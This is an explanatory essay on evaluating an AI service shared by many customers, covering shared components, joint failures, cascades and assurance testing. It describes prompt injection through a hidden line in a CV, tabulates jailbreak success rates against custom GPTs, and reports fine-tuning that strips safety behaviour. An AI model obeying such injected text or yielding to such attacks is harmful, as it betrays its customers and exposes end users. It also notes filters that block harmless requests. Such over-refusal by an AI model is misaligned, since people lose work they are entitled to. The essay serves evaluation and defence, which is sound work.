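# Evaluating an AI service used by many independent customers

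## One service, many separate customers

A business that wants an AI assistant in its product can usually pay another company for access to an existing model instead of training its own. It can then write instructions for the model, connect its own data and offer the result under its own name. Hundreds of products from unrelated businesses can run on one model. Evaluating such a service means judging whether it is safe for everyone those products reach, which takes more work than checking the model alone or checking the products one at a time.

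The provider is the organisation that runs the AI service and sells access to it. A customer is a business that builds a product on the service. Customers are independent of each other and do not share results. An end user is a person who uses a customer's product or whom the product judges, so a job applicant is an end user of the software that scores her CV, even if she never uses it herself.

A customer's configuration is everything the customer sets, including the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before an end user writes anything), the tools the model may call, the documents it can search, filters, thresholds and any fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). A deployment is one customer's running product, which consists of the service and that customer's configuration, data and end users. A shared component is a part that serves several customers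 at once. The model is a shared component, and a safety filter, a cache (a store of recent results, kept for speed) or a connector (code that links the model to outside software) can be one too.

A hypothetical general-purpose assistant has 200 customers. A bank uses it to answer questions about accounts and loans, a clinic to answer patients' questions from its own leaflets, a recruiter to score CVs, and a school to tutor pupils. Some of the other 196 customers use it for similar work, and several of them also screen job applicants. Even if every customer tested its product before launch, the provider tested the model, and all the tests passed, the service could still be unsafe, and nobody involved would be well placed to notice.

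### Who sees what

The provider can learn a good deal from the traffic it sees. In *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million transcripts from the interface that businesses' own software uses to call Anthropic's Claude models, and described how those businesses used the models. Their method was meant to protect privacy.

The purpose of a request is harder to tell from the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why, and that safety systems refuse some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones because they currently lack that information. A question about which medicines are dangerous together might come from a nurse at the clinic or from someone planning a poisoning. The provider usually doesn't see what happens to the answer either.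 The clinic's software might show it to a doctor for approval or send it straight to a patient.

A customer, by contrast, knows what its product is for, who uses it and what they complain about, but it sees only that product and little of the model inside. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says that businesses that modify a model may lack the access or information they need to find the risks they have added, and that the model's developer is unlikely to predict every modification.

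Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical case in which an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier marks the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The exchange ends in a formal report, though the employee was only momentarily stressed. This can happen even if no component malfunctions. Neumann and Singh argue that an audit of the model alone would miss the problem, and that an audit of the finished chatbot might detect the bad outcome without finding its cause.

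An end user may be the only person with direct experience of several deployments. For example, a job applicant who writes to five employers may deal with the same service each time, though she will probably never learn that the employers used the same model.

### How 200 passes can hide a failure

The simplest problem is a configuration that nobody tested. The clinic tested its assistant with leaflets that its doctors had just written. It later connects an archive of older leaflets, some of which contradict the new ones, and does not repeat the test. The clinic is now using an untested product, even though the model has not changed.

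*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) shows how much such a change can matter. The study compared 34 models on clinical test questions, with evidence supplied in different ways. With clean evidence written by clinicians, all 34 became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors. Conflicting evidence made results worse, and a single distracting statement increased high-risk and overconfident failures before accuracy fell by much. Having the model run its own searches restored accuracy but not safety. So a clinic that monitored only accuracy after connecting the archive could easily miss the loss of safety.

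Errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. Suppose the recruiter and two other customers each mistakenly reject one qualified applicant in ten, and each considers that tolerable. If the mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all three is rejected by all of them about one time in a thousand. If the mistakes all come from the model misreading one CV layout, the figure is one in ten. Each customer's own test shows 10% either way, because a joint failure (a failure on the same case or person in several deployments at once) can't be detected from one deployment alone.

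A lawsuit in California involves roughly this kind of allegation. Derek Mobley claims that software from Workday, which many employers use to screen applicants, rejected him between 80 and 100 times, and that it discriminated by race, age and disability. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday denies this and says that its customers keep full control of hiring. The allegation remains unproven. In November 2026, the company asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued, among other things, that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, which came from two different companies and learned from different data. If that is right, customers share less of the software in which a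 common error could occur. The number of rejections doesn't by itself show that there was a common error, because the rejections could have had unrelated causes.

Separate tests are just as weak at detecting leaks between accounts. Asana, a maker of project-management software, ran a connector that let language models access its customers' data. UpGuard (2025), citing Asana's disclosure, reported that on 4 June 2025 the company found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. There was no outside attack. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected, and TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure lasted a month.

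The school in the invented service could test its tutor thoroughly and still miss such a bug. It would check that its own pupils' files came back correctly, but it has no bank records to look for and no right to plant any. Misuse can also be spread across accounts. A fraudster might use one customer's assistant to draft a payment reminder and another's to collect the names of a company's bookkeepers, and each customer would see only ordinary office work.

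A transferable attack is one that is found against one deployment but also works against others. Suppose someone hides a line of text in a CV that makes the recruiter's assistant abandon its instructions. The recruiter had considered this, found that an expert would need several days to write such a line, and decided that no one would go to that trouble for a recruitment firm. But the bank's assistant reads documents from loan applicants through the same model and the same filter, so the line may work there too, and the attacker would not have to repeat those days of work. Each customer therefore underestimates its risk when it weighs the effort of an attack against the value of its own product alone.

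### Is safety a property of the model?

All 200 customers share the same model, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that there is a built-in limit to what testing a model much harder can do about these problems. *AI safety is not a model property*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees when it writes the email. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails at all.

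More generally, whether an output does harm depends on facts about its use, which an adversary can keep from the model however it is trained. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive, such as email scanners. They also think it is far easier to detect misuse afterwards by looking at an account, which may have made hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. That advice is harder to apply to a service like the invented one, because what the provider sees as one account may be an entire customer, with thousands of end users mixed together.

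The claim is narrower than the title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and hostile instructions hidden in what the model reads. They also make exceptions within misuse. For example, they say a model should refuse to produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They still see some use in testing and training models for safety.

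Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Dangerous knowledge is probably the example that best supports this reply. If a model contains knowledge of how to make a pathogen spread more easily, that knowledge is present in both the school's deployment and the clinic's. Training the model to refuse and screening its outputs do not remove the knowledge, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, so an attacker who gets past those safeguards can reach it.

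Narayanan and Kapoor's answer was that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a bioweapon are obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. The strength of that answer depends on how much a given model adds to what a search engine offers, and models have improved since 2024. In 2025, Anthropic was unable to rule out that its Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or produce such weapons.

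O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence in *Deep Ignorance* that developers can change what a model knows. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

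Other results are more modest. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons information out of training data, the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities shrank by 33%. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* says that in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, harmful knowledge may survive filtering in the hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

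O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in context, for instance through a search tool. A customer that connects a search tool may thus restore, for its own deployment, some of the information the provider filtered out for all customers.

The distinction between model and configuration may become even less clear. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines each category of risky knowledge to a module that the provider can switch off. With four categories, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, so the provider could make virology knowledge available to a vetted laboratory but not to the school. The largest models tested had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production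 models. If providers adopt something like it, an evaluator will no longer be able to test a single model once for all 200 customers.

It is more useful for an evaluator to ask which hazards stay the same whatever a customer does, because the provider can test those once. Most misuse does vary by customer, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about it. But their slogan can lead evaluators to overlook the hazards that customers share. The misread CV layout and the hostile line of text both involve weaknesses in shared components, even though the size of the harm is visible only across deployments.

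### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of assessment involved. A downstream assessment looks at a system in its context of use, as traditional safety engineering does. An upstream assessment looks at what a general-purpose model can do, largely apart from any particular application.

Downstream work starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose. Engineers trace it back to the human or technical failures that could cause it, then add controls until the risk is acceptable. They set out the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Nearly all of this analysis can change with the context. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who move unpredictably,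 so it needs limits on the force it applies. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work.

Upstream work consists mostly of benchmarks and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The results can look alarming next to engineering practice, because attempts to bypass models' safeguards with prompts succeed in tens of per cent of cases, while downstream targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models are unacceptable, because acceptability depends on how a model is used, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

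A provider would probably find it hard to certify its model for every use in advance. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has a category for parts that engineers analyse without knowing which vehicle they will go into, called the "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this analysis is difficult. Their example is an electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back, and covering all the possibilities is more complex than analysing one actual design. The invented service has 200 configurations, compared with a motor's handful of layouts, and a customer can rewrite its own configuration in an afternoon. The provider can narrow the problem by publishing assumptions of use, the written conditions a customer must meet for the provider's safety claims to hold,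 but it then relies on customers to meet them.

In the invented service, the provider does the upstream assessment and each of the 200 customers does a downstream one. None of these 201 assessments covers the deployments' combined effect on people. Safety engineering's concept of common cause failure fits part of this gap. In such a failure, a single underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, brings down several systems at nearly the same time. A shared software design can also make systems fail in the same way. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and they say engineers should check whether two adaptations of one model inherit the same weakness. Such checks need a view of the whole design, which an aircraft manufacturer has but nobody has when 200 independent customers use a service. The provider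 comes closest because it at least knows what the customers share.

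## Listing the deployments and what they share

The provider knows what its customers share, but an evaluator can make little use of that knowledge until someone writes it down. A table is enough, with a row for each deployment and a column for each component. The invented service needs seven columns: model version, safety filter, cache, connectors, memory, retrieval store and hosting route. Memory is whatever the service keeps about an end user from one conversation to the next. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the service searches before the model answers. The hosting route is the path a customer's requests take to the model, which may run straight to the provider's servers or through a cloud company that resells access.

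For four of the 200 customers, the table might look like this:

| Deployment | Model version | Safety filter | Cache | Memory | Retrieval store | Connectors | Hosting route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | June | Provider's | Provider's | None | Provider's | Document reader; bank's account system | Direct |
| Clinic | March | Cloud company's | None | None | Clinic's own copy of the provider's software | None | Cloud company |
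| Recruiter | June | Provider's | Provider's | None | None | Document reader | Direct |
| School | June | Provider's | Provider's | Provider's | Provider's | School's pupil records | Direct |
| *Who can inspect it* | Provider | Provider; cloud company for the clinic | Provider | Provider | Provider for the software; each customer for its documents | Provider for the document reader; bank and school for their own | Provider and cloud company |

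All four use the same model, but the clinic has stayed on the March version because that is the one it tested. The clinic also runs its own copy of the provider's search software. Bank documents never enter that copy, so they can't leak through it. But if the software tends to rank old documents above new ones, it will do so at the clinic, the bank and the school. It therefore helps to record whether customers share a running component or only its design. Either can repeat the same error for all of them, but a shared running component can also leak data between them.

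The evaluator can find whom to ask in the bottom row, and the answer may require splitting a cell. Neumann and Singh point out that a content-moderation service looks like a single component from outside, while its operator sees a model, further filters, human review queues and layers of customisation. The bank and the school both use the provider's filter, but the provider may have set it more strictly for the school, in which case they share the filter's code but not its behaviour.

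Some cells will stay empty because nobody who knows the answer is willing to give it. To be cautious, the evaluator should treat the components in those cells as different when deciding whether one customer's test result also holds for another, and as shared when looking for leaks and repeated errors.

### Which tests to run once

If a test's result depends only on what the rows share, the evaluator needs to run it only once. For example, the model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen spread more easily depends only on the model version, so the evaluator tests the March and June versions once each. Whether the service refuses a harmful request also depends on the filter. The four customers use two combinations of version and filter, so two runs give a baseline for all of them. A system prompt can also change the result, so the evaluator repeats a sample of the requests in each deployment.

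Tests for leaks need at least two accounts. To find out whether the school can reach the bank's documents, the evaluator uses one account to plant a document in the shared retrieval store and another to search for it. The cache needs a similar test. One such test can cover every customer whose account has the same settings.

Other questions have a different answer for each deployment. Only a test of the clinic's deployment can show whether its leaflets lead the model to recommend a wrong dose. Similarly, the recruiter's own threshold determines which applicants it rejects.

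The hidden line of text in a CV needs both kinds of test. The bank and the recruiter share the document reader, the model version and the filter, so the evaluator can test once whether the line gets through all three. At the recruiter, a hijacked assistant might raise one applicant's score, but at the bank it is connected to the account system, and the evaluator has to find out what it could do there.

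Evaluators can easily misjudge which tests belong in the first group. A quick check is to run a supposedly universal test in two deployments that are as different as possible, such as the bank and the school. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, something in the configuration affects them, and the test has to be run separately for each deployment.

### How a change in one component spreads

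Suppose the provider updates the document reader, which turns uploaded files into plain text, and the new version drops anything printed in the margin. Some applicants list their qualifications there. Without them, the model scores a CV below the recruiter's threshold, and the recruiter's software sends a rejection. At the bank, the same update removes a note on a payslip saying that the amount is weekly, so the model treats the amount as a monthly salary. The model, the filter and both customers' instructions are unchanged, and each would still pass its own test.

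Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way components affect one another through their inputs and outputs. They sort components partly by function. A retrieval store adds information, a system prompt changes how the model handles a request, memory brings in facts about the end user, and a filter removes material. Another group changes only the form of the answer. The seven columns don't cover that group, because it is often part of the customer's own software. If the clinic sends answers as text messages and cuts them off at 300 characters, patients may never see a warning at the end of the model's answer. For each row, an evaluator therefore has to trace the answer from the model to what the end user receives.

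Recording the order in which a request passes through each row's components helps the evaluator decide what to retest after a change. In every row that contains the changed component, the evaluator can retest everything that comes after it. If the document reader changes, that means testing the bank and the recruiter from end to end, but not the clinic or the school.

The order isn't always fixed. A classifier's output may determine which path a request takes, and an agent (a model that chooses its own next steps) may pick its tools in the middle of a job. The connectors column should therefore list every tool the model can call, including those it has never used, and some tests should force requests down the rare paths.

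Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often cascades cause harm. The clinical study of 34 models is evidence for one step in such a cascade, from the documents to the model's answer. The table takes so little work that it is justified without knowing how often cascades cause harm, but the case for testing every combination of components is much weaker without that figure.

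### A test score belongs to a route

The hosting route can completely determine a safety score. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) is a benchmark of harmful requests in 335 categories, taken largely from government rules on AI. The evaluation sent 2,680 prompts in four languages to each of 14 models. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

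OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged a perfect 1.00, but a moderation filter had blocked every prompt before it reached either model. Their scores therefore measure the filter and don't show how either model would have answered. The other 12 models, which did answer the prompts, averaged between 0.17 and 0.89.

The 0.89 is for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. It scored only 0.21 on automated decision-making and 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries, the categories closest to the recruiter's and the clinic's work. Claude Opus 4.8 without the filter may or may not do much better.

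If the invented service's provider published a perfect score of this kind, the bank, the recruiter and the school could rely on it to some extent, because they use the direct route. The clinic could not, because its requests go through the cloud company, which runs a different filter in front of an older version of the model. The provider could fix this by sending the same prompts through the clinic's route, and by also testing each model version with the filter switched off to show what protection remains if the filter fails.

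A filter with a perfect score may also block harmless requests, which *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure. A filter that stops every prompt about automated decisions could stop some of the work the recruiter is paying for, and one that is too strict about medicines could leave a patient without an answer. The evaluator should send ordinary requests by each route along with the harmful ones. The benchmark also relied on a single model as judge, which may have biased the scores, though this matters less for the two perfect scores because those requests were clearly blocked.

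The provider has even less control if customers can download the model and run it on their own machines. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who release models this way often have no practical means of monitoring what others do with them. The paper examines the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About three quarters of the models had some safety-specific information, but it often consisted of general disclaimers without test methods or observed failures, which isn't enough for an evaluator to fill in a row of the table.

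### Customers who share their instructions

System prompts belong in a table of shared components because businesses copy them from one another, even though each customer writes its own. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, taken from four public collections. To look for reuse between vendors, they compared 95 of the prompts, the longest for each combination of vendor and product type.

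Word-for-word overlap was concentrated in a few pairs. In the prompt of RooCode, a coding assistant, 54% of the five-word sequences also appeared in the prompt of Cline, another coding assistant, which is unsurprising because RooCode began as a public copy of Cline's code. Tencent's CodeBuddy shared 50% with Cline, and its opening description of itself was identical to Cline's apart from the name. Anthropic's browser extension and Perplexity's browser assistant had a 40% overlap, but the text alone can't show whether one influenced the other or both followed a common convention.

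Prompts can also be close in meaning while sharing hardly any words. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915 on a measure of similar meaning, where 1 is the maximum, but 0.014 on literal overlap. Across the sample, the two measures correlated at only 0.175. A search for copied text would therefore miss many prompts that give a model much the same job in different words.

For the invented service, this is a reason to add an eighth column recording where each system prompt came from. If the provider offers a sample prompt for recruitment, several of the customers that screen applicants may have started from it, and any flaw in the sample would then be in all of their products. The provider is well placed to check for this because the prompts pass through its servers, at least on the direct route. Comparing every pair among 200 prompts takes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 comparisons,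 which is a small job for a computer, though the provider's contracts may require it to ask the customers first.

The sample is a poor basis for guessing how much copying the provider would find. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed 376 of the 407 prompts, and Patsakis and colleagues could not verify that these were complete, accurate or correctly dated. For 341 of the files, no second collection had a near-duplicate to check them against. The vendors also include many AI companies and makers of coding tools, whose prompts people take the trouble to extract. Clinics and recruiters that all buy from one provider might copy from each other much more or much less.

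Anthropic published the other 31 prompts itself, which allowed a partial check of the leaked ones. For five of its models, the collections held both an official and a leaked version. On average, 76% of the five-word sequences in the official text also appeared in the leaked one, though for one model it was only 38%. The leaked versions were 6.6 times as long, and much of the additional text was instructions for using tools. If the leaks are roughly right, an evaluator who relies on a company's published prompt may see only a small part of what the model receives. It is better to ask for the full text, including the tool descriptions.

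### What the EU expects a provider to know

European law gives some providers a reason to keep such a table. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code, published on 10 July 2025, to give companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

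The Code is addressed to whoever places the model on the market. If the invented provider developed its own model, the Code is addressed to that provider, and its 200 customers are "downstream providers" under the Act. If it only hosts another company's model, the Code is addressed to that company. The European Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

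Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Sources date its first formal requests for information to either 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some of the requests concerned safety, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

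The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists the number of business users and the number of end users among the potential sources of systemic risk (Appendix 1.3.3). The Code sets no threshold for either number, but a provider can't treat the size of its customer base as irrelevant.

Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. That expectation reflects integrations the provider is planning or considering for the model, as well as existing integrations of similar models that the provider knows about, if it can't rule out a similar use of its own model. The provider of the invented service knows that the bank has connected its account system, so testing the model without tools would not satisfy this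 requirement if access to such systems affects a systemic risk.

That condition matters because the chapter is about systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, and must consider examples such as discrimination and threats to public health. But a leaflet that misleads a few of the clinic's patients would probably not count as a systemic risk.

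The Code doesn't explicitly require a provider to ask every customer what it has built. Where the provider doesn't know the integrations, Samwald and colleagues' text mostly requires it to account for what it doesn't know. It should consider whatever software around the model it can reasonably foresee. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, it must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how customers will integrate the model, justify its view that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must update the report if a material change in integrations means the justification may no longer hold. It must also keep a detailed description of the integrations it does know about, in case the AI Office asks for it.

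The provider can therefore replace an unknown cell in the component table with a written assumption. It might assume, for instance, that no customer lets the model send payments without a person's approval. It would then have to say that its assessment fails if a customer allows this, and would need some way of finding out whether any customer does.

Customers can partly fill in the provider's side of the table. Signatories to the transparency chapter agree to give downstream providers relevant documentation on request, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a dedicated channel through which a customer can report a model provider to the Commission if it suspects the provider of breaking the rules. The clinic could use the documentation to learn more about the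 March version of the model, but it would still have to ask the cloud company about the filter.

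## Testing a single deployment

Some questions about a service have different answers for each deployment, so the evaluator has to test each one separately. For the clinic, this means deciding which harms matter there, holding the configuration constant, building test cases, choosing how to score the answers, running the test and finding the cause of any failures.

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to try this kind of testing on real products. The pilot paired 17 deployers (organisations that had an application built on generative AI) with 16 specialist testing firms. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the foundation matched the others. The application had to be live or on its way to launch, the tests had to cover the whole application and not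 just the model, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff, and five were for customers or the public.

The organisers' report is good evidence of how firms test and what obstacles they face. But the organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the report gives no failure rates and can't show whether the tests caught the failures that mattered.

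A successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists it as ongoing. It extended testing to agents, data leakage and prompt injection (hostile instructions that override the customer's own), according to *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025). In the sandbox, for example, Asenion tested a recruitment application from impress.ai, and Vulcan tested a public chatbot from the retailer FairPrice Group, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World*.

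### Naming the harms

Each deployer in the pilot first named the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate answers came up most often, followed by breaches of the deployer's industry rules and by offensive or harmful content. The useful entries named specific risks. For example, Checkmate, which runs a fact-checking service for suspicious messages, worried that attackers would get it to label a scam as genuine, and MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, was concerned about unfair bias.

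Some pairs started from a published list of AI risks and rated each one for their application. Others asked the deployer what could go wrong for it and for the people affected. The foundation found the second approach faster, though a deployer may later have to justify the risks it left out. A clinic could reasonably start by asking its doctors what could go wrong, then check a published list for gaps.

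In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They advise splitting a risk into smaller ones only if the parts need different remedies. They kept medical, legal and financial advice separate so that they could leave out any test that didn't suit a particular application. A biology tutor, for example, has to answer some medical questions, so a test that penalises every medical answer would be useless for it.

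The clinic's assistant also exists to give medical information, so its list needs narrower entries than "medical advice". It might include giving a dose that the leaflet doesn't support, leaving out a warning, and reassuring a patient who needs urgent care. It should also include refusing a question that the leaflets answer. Testers at Changi Airport measured this last problem as the share of refused requests that its chatbot should have handled.

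### Freezing the configuration

Before testing, the evaluator records everything that could affect an answer and asks the clinic not to change it. That covers the March version of the model, the system prompt, the cloud company's filter, the search software, the exact set of leaflets and the rule that cuts text messages off at 300 characters. If the clinic changes any of these during the test, the early and late results will come from different products.

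A system prompt alone can make a large difference to how safely a model responds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, tested the same cybersecurity model from Cisco in three setups, using 400 harmful requests. The model passed a test if it refused the request or handled it safely. It passed 54.25% of the tests without a system prompt (183 failures), 93.00% with one (28 failures), and 98.25% with a system prompt and a filter on inputs and outputs (7 failures).

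The effect may be smaller for other models, because this one had received little safety training and depended more on its instructions. The developers ran the test themselves and don't report how many harmless requests the prompt and filter blocked. But a customer who deleted that system prompt to save money on each request would have had more than six times as many failures, and a test of the original configuration would not have revealed the increase.

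*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how well custom GPTs resist attack. These are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions, files and tools and publish in OpenAI's store. The researchers sampled 14,904 of them, but their counts by category show that the overall rates are based on 4,648. They tried seven kinds of attack on the custom GPTs and sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's base models.

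| Attack | Custom GPTs that failed | Base models that failed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play to obtain instructions for explosives | 96.51% | 4 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 92.90% | 0 |
| Writing a phishing email | 91.22% | 0 |
| Writing another message to steal a password | 80.08% | 0 |
| Writing malware inside a fictional scene | 69.47% | 2 |
| Reverse psychology to obtain piracy sites | 51.38% | 4 |
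| Taking on a persona that ignores all rules | 5.98% | 1 |

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customisation often weakens a model's defences. The phishing and password results support this conclusion best, since no base model failed those tests. The role-play result is less clear, because half the base models had the same weakness. GPT-4 failed the persona attack, which nearly all the custom GPTs resisted. The study reports only a yes or no for each base model and attack, so chance could have decided some of those results.

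It is also uncertain which base models the custom GPTs ran on. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked the GPTs that had resisted every attack, and those that had failed every one, which model they used. All that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, but models don't reliably identify their own version, and GPT-4 Turbo wasn't among the eight models tested.

Comparing the custom GPTs with each other avoids some of these problems. The malware prompt worked on 88.28% of the programming GPTs but only 39.06% of the image-making GPTs. This suggests that what a product is set up to do affects how it responds to an attack, though the rates may not hold for newer models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a deployment is as safe as its base model, or that it is less safe.

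Fine-tuning goes further than a system prompt because it changes the model itself. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 300 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded between 0.33% and 8.72% of the time, depending on the model. Afterward, they succeeded about 97% of the time on all five.

Few legitimate customers would train a model on harmful examples, but Goel and colleagues also found that harmless training data made a model's answers more harmful in several categories. They show this in a chart without exact rates. The same could happen if the recruiter fine-tuned the model on its old interview notes, even if only to improve summaries, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

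Goel and colleagues propose limiting the damage by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a larger penalty when a training example looks risky. With this method, attacks succeeded between 1.67% and 9.06% of the time after the same harmful training. A provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers could adopt something similar, although the results come from five small models and may not carry over to a much larger one.

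### Building the test cases

The testers in the pilot used four kinds of test, often in combination. They simulated unusual but innocent situations for ten of the 17 applications, made application-specific test data for nine, red-teamed seven and ran standard benchmarks on five. They used benchmarks only for general risks such as toxic content. A standard benchmark can't check whether an answer agrees with a company's internal documents, because the benchmark's writers haven't seen those documents.

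Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Most deployers had few historical records. Those with records sometimes had to remove personal details or have an expert mark the right answers, and confidentiality rules restricted what some testers could see. Recordings of live use might have helped, but they weren't an option during the pilot, and many applications don't store enough detail.

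The testers therefore created much of their own test data. Verify AI used a language model to write questions based on the source document for a road-safety chatbot. Guardrails AI worked with staff at Changi Airport to invent types of traveller, then generated many questions those travellers might ask. Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant by removing values and adding wrong numbers and faulty logic.

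Questions generated from a document are convenient because the right answer is in the document. But they tend to repeat its wording and cover only its topics. A patient might ask whether "the little white ones" are safe with wine, which the leaflets may not mention. The clinic would do better to start with questions from its phone line, with names removed, and use generated questions for serious subjects that patients rarely raise. It should also include cases where an old leaflet contradicts a new one, because the archive may contain both.

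Most of the pilot's testers used only a few hundred cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and much of that time went to deciding what to test.

Buying a test from a specialist doesn't guarantee that anyone has done this preparation. Alex Leung, co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026) that many testers may simply run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. His firm sells tailored tests, so he has an interest in saying this, but the pilot's experience with benchmarks suggests the same. He was commenting on a scheme to accredit testing firms that Singapore had announced in May 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported its introduction in October.

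### Scoring the answers and checking the scorer

If the right answer is a number, such as a dose, a few lines of code can compare it with what the assistant wrote. Free text is harder to check. Most of the pilot's testers used another language model to judge it, and most also used human reviewers. Human review alone would have been too slow and expensive for large tests. (The counts are 14 applications with model judges and 13 with human reviewers in the report's text, and the reverse in its table.)

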